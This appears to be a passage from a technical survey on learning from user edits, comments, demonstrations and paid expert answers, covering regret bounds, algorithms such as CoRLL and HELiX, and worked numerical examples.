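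Hidden derivations add two requirements. The condition requires only that some derivation of the corrected sentence be good enough, but the proof applies the condition to the derivation the system picks, so the system must pick a good enough one. The system must also be able to produce the corrected sentence. If a translator uses a word that the system has no phrase for, the sentence has no derivation and therefore no features. Sokolov and colleagues suggest that light edits may be better than full ones for this reason.

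Their experiment used 10,881 French sentences with machine translations that people had corrected. The researchers fitted w* to 2,000 of these corrections. The feedback came from a simulated user, who went down the system's list of 1,000 candidate translations and returned the first one that was α-informative under w*. Regret fell for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the difference between the weakest and the strongest feedback was much smaller than the factor of ten in the bound. Scaling the updates by s_t made learning faster.

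The researchers also checked whether an improvement under w* brought a translation closer to the human correction. They measured closeness by translation edit rate, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, relative to sentence length.

| Simulated feedback | Sentences | Closer to the human correction | Equally close | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-informative without slack (α = 0.1) | 5,725 | 52% | 24% | 24% |
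| With slack | 1,155 | 33% | 21% | 47% |

Even in the first row, where utility always rose, about a quarter of the sentences moved further from what the person had written. The system had only 14 features, and no weighting of them reproduces a translator's judgement. Translators could therefore still have corrections to make even if regret under w* were zero.

### Drafts that users rewrite

Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to writing assistants in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. (This is Aaron Tucker, not the Tucker of the exoskeleton trials.) For example, a language model drafts a reply to a complaint, and the user either sends it or edits it first. Each edit shows that the user prefers the new text to the draft, so nobody has to pay for labels.

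The perceptron's proof needs a utility that is linear in the features, which a neural network doesn't provide. Tucker and colleagues instead assume a learner that predicts which of two texts the user prefers. Its loss on a pair is the utility it would lose by following its own prediction. If these losses add up to B_T over T rounds, then

Reg_T / T ≤ B_T / (αT) + (1/(αT)) Σ_t ξ_t

The model always presents the text it scores highest, so it ranks every draft above the user's edit, and its loss on each pair equals the improvement the user made. B_T is therefore the total improvement from all the edits. For the linear perceptron, B_T is at most 2R‖w*‖√T, which recovers the earlier bound. No such limit is known for a deep network, as Tucker and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem gives a condition the learner has to meet but doesn't prove that a deep network meets it.

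The CoRLL algorithm trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the edited text more probable relative to the draft while keeping the model close to its starting point. A language model cannot search all possible texts for the highest-scoring one, so CoRLL samples k drafts and presents the best of them. In the two largest experiments, k was 1. Because CoRLL chooses only among the drafts it sampled, an edit can score higher than the draft it presents, just as a path made by hand can outscore every path a robot has sampled.

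All the edits came from a second language model, the "expert", whose preferences also defined the hidden utility. In one version, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens (words or parts of words) of each draft. Rewriting five tokens was enough to steadily improve a 7-billion-parameter model at summarising Reddit posts. In another version, the expert wrote several texts and returned the worst of those that still beat the draft. If none did, a noisy variant returned the best of them anyway. These harmful corrections became more common as the model improved, reaching over 35% in summarisation and over 45% in a task with a helpful assistant.

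GPT-4 compared summaries from each trained model with summaries from the original model. It preferred those from the model trained on edits 67% of the time, with or without the noise, and those from a model trained on comparisons between two of its own drafts 56% of the time. The edits had an advantage here because each one showed the learner some of the expert's own writing.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

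An edit provides a better text, a preference for that text over the draft, and a measure of how much work the draft caused. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that use each of these. The learner starts with a log of past edits and then serves users for T rounds. Its loss in each round is the edit distance, which measures how much the user changes the draft. The regret compares the learner with the policy that minimizes expected edit distance plus a penalty for departing from the original model.

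The theory makes two assumptions about the editor. First, if the best policy is three times as likely to write text A as text B, the editor must be three times as likely to turn B into A as to turn A into B. An editor who never makes a text worse violates this assumption, because they would never turn A into B. Second, the editor must have a probability of at least γ, where γ is greater than zero, of turning any draft into the best text in a single edit.

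Under these assumptions, imitating the edited texts leaves an error of order (1 − γ)D even with unlimited data, where D is the average distance between the original model and the best policy. This error is roughly a tenth of D when γ = 0.9 and nine tenths when γ = 0.1. Learning from preferences avoids this error because it uses only the direction of each edit, but it needs a log with enough different texts to distinguish the candidate policies. Learning a model of the edit distance works best when that distance is easy to predict.

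Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on email writing and summarisation tasks from Gao and colleagues (2024), in which an assistant must learn a user's unstated wishes from edits alone. Both studies used a language model as the user. A "strong" user edited for every item on a hidden list, such as "brief" and "second person narrative", while a "weak" user edited for only a few items each time. The table shows the average edit distance over 200 test rounds, relative to the length of the draft. The test user was always strong, so the columns differ only in which user produced the training edits.

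| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation learned almost nothing about summaries from the weak user, as the theory predicts. On the strong user's summaries, DPO did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. The researchers mention that DPO produced models that repeated themselves until they ran out of space, and say they trimmed the repetitions. In the last row, a bandit algorithm chose one of the three trained models for each round according to past edit distances. It was never far from the best method, but its worst shortfall was 0.159,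 practically the same as the 0.161 for the model trained on both losses together.

### An edit that fixes only the easy fault

Edit distance is easy to record, but it scores an unedited text as perfect. Suppose an assistant can write four kinds of reply to customers' questions, and the employee who checks the replies gives brevity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 2.

| Reply | Brevity | Accuracy | Utility |
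|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with some errors | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Short, with the same errors | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| One line that answers almost nothing | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Short and correct | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

The assistant uses the preference perceptron with weights of zero and happens to start with the long reply. The employee takes a minute to shorten it but leaves the errors in, because checking the facts would take half an hour. By her own standard, the edit gains 0.6 of a possible 1.3, so it is α-informative for any α up to 0.46.

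The edit changed brevity by 0.6 and left accuracy unchanged, so the new weights are (0.6, 0). The assistant now ranks replies by brevity alone and sends the next customer the one-line reply. Its regret rises from 1.3 to 1.5.

If the employee replaces the one-line reply with a short and correct one, the weights become (0.3, 0.9) and the assistant writes short and correct replies from then on. If she is too busy to correct it, the weights never change and the regret stays at 1.5 per reply. Had the assistant ignored her earlier edit, its regret would have been only 1.3 per reply. The regret bound counts each uncorrected reply as slack, as it does the small errors that the racecar's teachers ignored, although the error here is larger.

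An assistant that imitated the edited text would have written the short reply with errors, for a regret of 0.7. The perceptron goes further than the editor did in the direction of her edit. That helps if her edit moved toward the best text but fell short, and does harm if she was fixing one fault and neglecting another. Edit distance doesn't reveal the harm in this case, because she makes no edits to the one-line reply.

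### Comments as evidence

The employee could have avoided the misunderstanding by commenting "too long, and check the dates". In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) prove a regret bound for a learner that receives only comments, not scores. The bound compares the learner with the best available action.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text that fully describes the situation, such as "this user enjoys fantasy films from the 21st century". Two tools connect the hypotheses to the comments and the actions.

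- **The reward mapping** gives the reward, between 0 and 1, that every action would have if a hypothesis were true.
- **The verifier** takes an action, the comment on it and a hypothesis, and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the comment is consistent with the hypothesis.

The verifier checks only whether the comments contradict a hypothesis, not whether the hypothesis is true. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a game of guessing coin tosses. If the learner guesses heads and receives the comment "match", the comment rules out a coin that never lands heads, but not a coin that lands heads half the time.

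How fast the learner can succeed depends on how much the comments reveal about the reward. The transfer eluder dimension measures this. It is the length of the longest list of actions in which, for every action, there are two hypotheses that fit the expected comments on all the earlier actions but whose rewards for that action differ by more than ε. Xu and colleagues calculate it for a learner that must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S possibilities for each step.

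| Comment on an attempt | Order of the dimension | S = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole attempt is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | SL | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the person fixes one fault and ignores everything after it, like the employee who only shortened the reply. Stopping early does no harm here because the verifier accounts for this habit and infers nothing about the later steps. It misleads a learner that has no information about where or why the editor stopped.

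The algorithm, HELiX, repeats the following steps.

1. Discard every hypothesis whose total verifier loss exceeds the lowest total by more than a set allowance.
2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, take it.
3. Otherwise, find the hypothesis and action that promise the highest reward, and take that action.

Step 3 is optimistic, so either the action is as good as predicted or the comment on it helps eliminate a hypothesis. If N is the number of hypotheses that the verifier can distinguish at a fine resolution and d is the transfer eluder dimension, the regret is of order T^(3/4) (log N)^(1/4) √d, up to further logarithmic factors. The average regret then falls only as 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, it takes 100 million rounds to reach 0.01, compared with 10,000 if total regret grew as √T.

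To test the idea, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, play Battleship and Minesweeper. It proposed several hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. This method collected more reward than asking the model for a single line of reasoning and one action. The feedback was game output, such as hits and misses, not human comments. The theorem doesn't cover this version either, because a language model replaced the hypothesis set, the verifier and the reward mapping.

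### Misreadings that cancel and errors that remain

People write ambiguous comments, and any verifier will misread some of them. The theorem still holds as long as the true hypothesis has the lowest expected loss for every action.

Suppose a user wants short replies, and the rival hypothesis is that they want friendly ones. Because of misreadings, the verifier finds a contradiction with the truth in 20% of the comments and with the rival in 50%. The expected totals are 20 and 50 after 100 comments, and 2,000 and 5,000 after 10,000. The gap grows in proportion to the number of comments, T, while the random variation in each total grows only with √T, from about 5 to about 50. An allowance of order √T therefore keeps the truth and eventually excludes the rival. With the allowance in the proof, excluding the rival takes about 450 comments.

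The allowance is also why the bound is so weak. Xu and colleagues show that the regret is of order √(d × allowance × T), so it grows as T^(3/4) when the allowance is of order √T. If the verifier's loss has more structure, such as a squared error, a nearly constant allowance is enough and the rate returns to √T.

Errors from consistently misreading comments don't average out. For example, some people write "fine" when they are disappointed. If the verifier always takes this as approval, it may find that comments contradict the true hypothesis more often than they contradict a rival, and further comments then only make the learner more certain of the wrong hypothesis. Xu and colleagues state that if the true hypothesis's expected loss can exceed the minimum by up to Δ, the regret bound gains a linear term of order √Δ per round. A Δ of 0.01 could therefore add about 0.1 per round to the bound.

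An error in the reward mapping continues to cause losses even when the learner has found the right hypothesis. Let δ be the largest error in any reward. Suppose δ = 0.05, and the mapping scores the best reply, worth 0.80, at 0.75 and another reply, worth 0.72, at 0.77. The learner picks the second reply every time and loses 0.08 per round. The loss per round can be at most 2δ, when the mapping overrates one action by δ and underrates the other by δ. The comments can't correct this mistake because they only help to choose between hypotheses, so the loss over T rounds can reach 2δT. In this example, the loss is 800 after 10,000 rounds and 80,000 after a million, when T^(3/4) is only about 32,000.

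### Learning from answers that are merely correct

Some users ignore the draft and write their own answer. This gives the system one demonstration, though many other answers may have been just as good. A mathematical problem, for example, can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the learner with the person who wrote the answers, rather than with the best possible answers. The learner aims to earn nearly as much reward as this demonstrator, who may be far from optimal. The analysis assumes only that the rule for judging answers belongs to a known set of M candidate rules, and leaves open how the demonstrator picks an answer. Behaviour cloning normally assumes that the demonstrator's own habits belong to a known set. Joshi and colleagues prove that imitating the answers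 by maximum likelihood can fail under their weaker assumption, because there are too many ways to choose among correct answers.

With m demonstrations, their own method falls short of the demonstrator by at most the order of

√(s log M / m) + log M / m

where s is the demonstrator's shortfall against the best answers. With log M = 20 and m = 10,000, this is 0.002 for a perfect demonstrator and about 0.016 for one who loses 0.1 per answer. The number of correct answers doesn't appear in it. However, the set of rules can be enormous. If a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters does the judging, log M can be as high as 32 million (in bits), and an accuracy of 0.01 would take billions of demonstrations even if they were all perfect.

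This standard would count the short customer reply with errors as a complete success because the employee produced it, even though it still loses 0.7 against the best reply. The same problem arose with drivers who chose poor routes, since a service could match them without ever finding the best road.

Showing the user two answers instead of one can make up for a mediocre demonstrator, provided the user can recognise the better answer. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator picks the right one slightly more than half the time. A learner that may give only one answer needs about 1/ε² demonstrations to detect this small bias and reach an accuracy of ε, while a learner that may give both needs none. For harder problems, where the learner cannot list every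 plausible answer, they prove that giving two or more answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, or from about 10,000 to about 100 when ε is 0.01.

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, object to how Joshi and colleagues measure regret when no candidate rule is exactly right. Joshi and colleagues compare the learner with the rule that accepts the most demonstrated answers, but a rule can score well by accepting nearly every answer, including wrong ones. Pour and colleagues compare the learner with the rule that most often identifies exactly the acceptable answers, and count a mistake only if the learner's answer is truly unacceptable.

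By this measure, regret depends heavily on the feedback. If the learner sees one correct answer per round but not whether its own answer was acceptable, its regret can grow in proportion to T, even with only three candidate rules. If it does get that information, its regret is at most of order √(T log T) for a fixed set of rules and answers. An edit could supply the information if users change unacceptable drafts and leave acceptable ones alone, but the employee who let the one-line reply go left an unacceptable draft unchanged.

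### Paying for an expert's answer

In the cases so far, the person's answer costs the system nothing. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study a system that has to pay for help from fallible experts, who may be people or other models. The system can use its own numerical prediction h_t for free, or pay a fee for expert j's answer M_{t,j}. It then applies a correction of its own to the expert's answer, so the usual roles are reversed. Its final prediction is

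M_{t,j} + c(M_{t,j} − h_t)

where c is a function, such as a cubic polynomial, that the system has to fix before it sees the answer. After every round it learns the true outcome.

Suppose an expert's temperature forecasts are always 3 degrees too high, apart from random errors with a mean square of 1. The fee is 1, and the system's own forecasts have a mean squared error of 4.

| What the system does | Squared error | Fee | Total |
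|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own forecast | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Buys the expert's forecast and uses it unchanged | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Buys it and subtracts 1 degree | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Buys it and subtracts 3 degrees | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The expert is worth paying only once the system has learned the correction. A system that judges the expert by the third row will stop buying forecasts and never collect the data it needs to reach the fourth. To address this, Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total error from learning the corrections grows at most logarithmically with the number of purchases. Their algorithm allows for this error when it estimates an expert's value, so that it doesn't rule out experts who might still prove useful.

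Regret compares the learner's expected costs, including fees, with those of an oracle that knows all the probabilities and chooses the best expert and correction in every round. Like the learner, the oracle must choose before it sees the answer. With high probability, the regret is of order √T log(T + 1). This bound assumes that known features of the situation determine the best corrections and the expected errors through fixed linear models. A human expert could violate this assumption by noticing that the system always subtracts 3 degrees and adjusting their forecasts to match.

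In tests on four data streams, the algorithm had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. But it needs to learn the true outcome after every round, as a weather service can when it measures the next day's temperature. A writing assistant that pays for an edit may never find out what the ideal text would have been.
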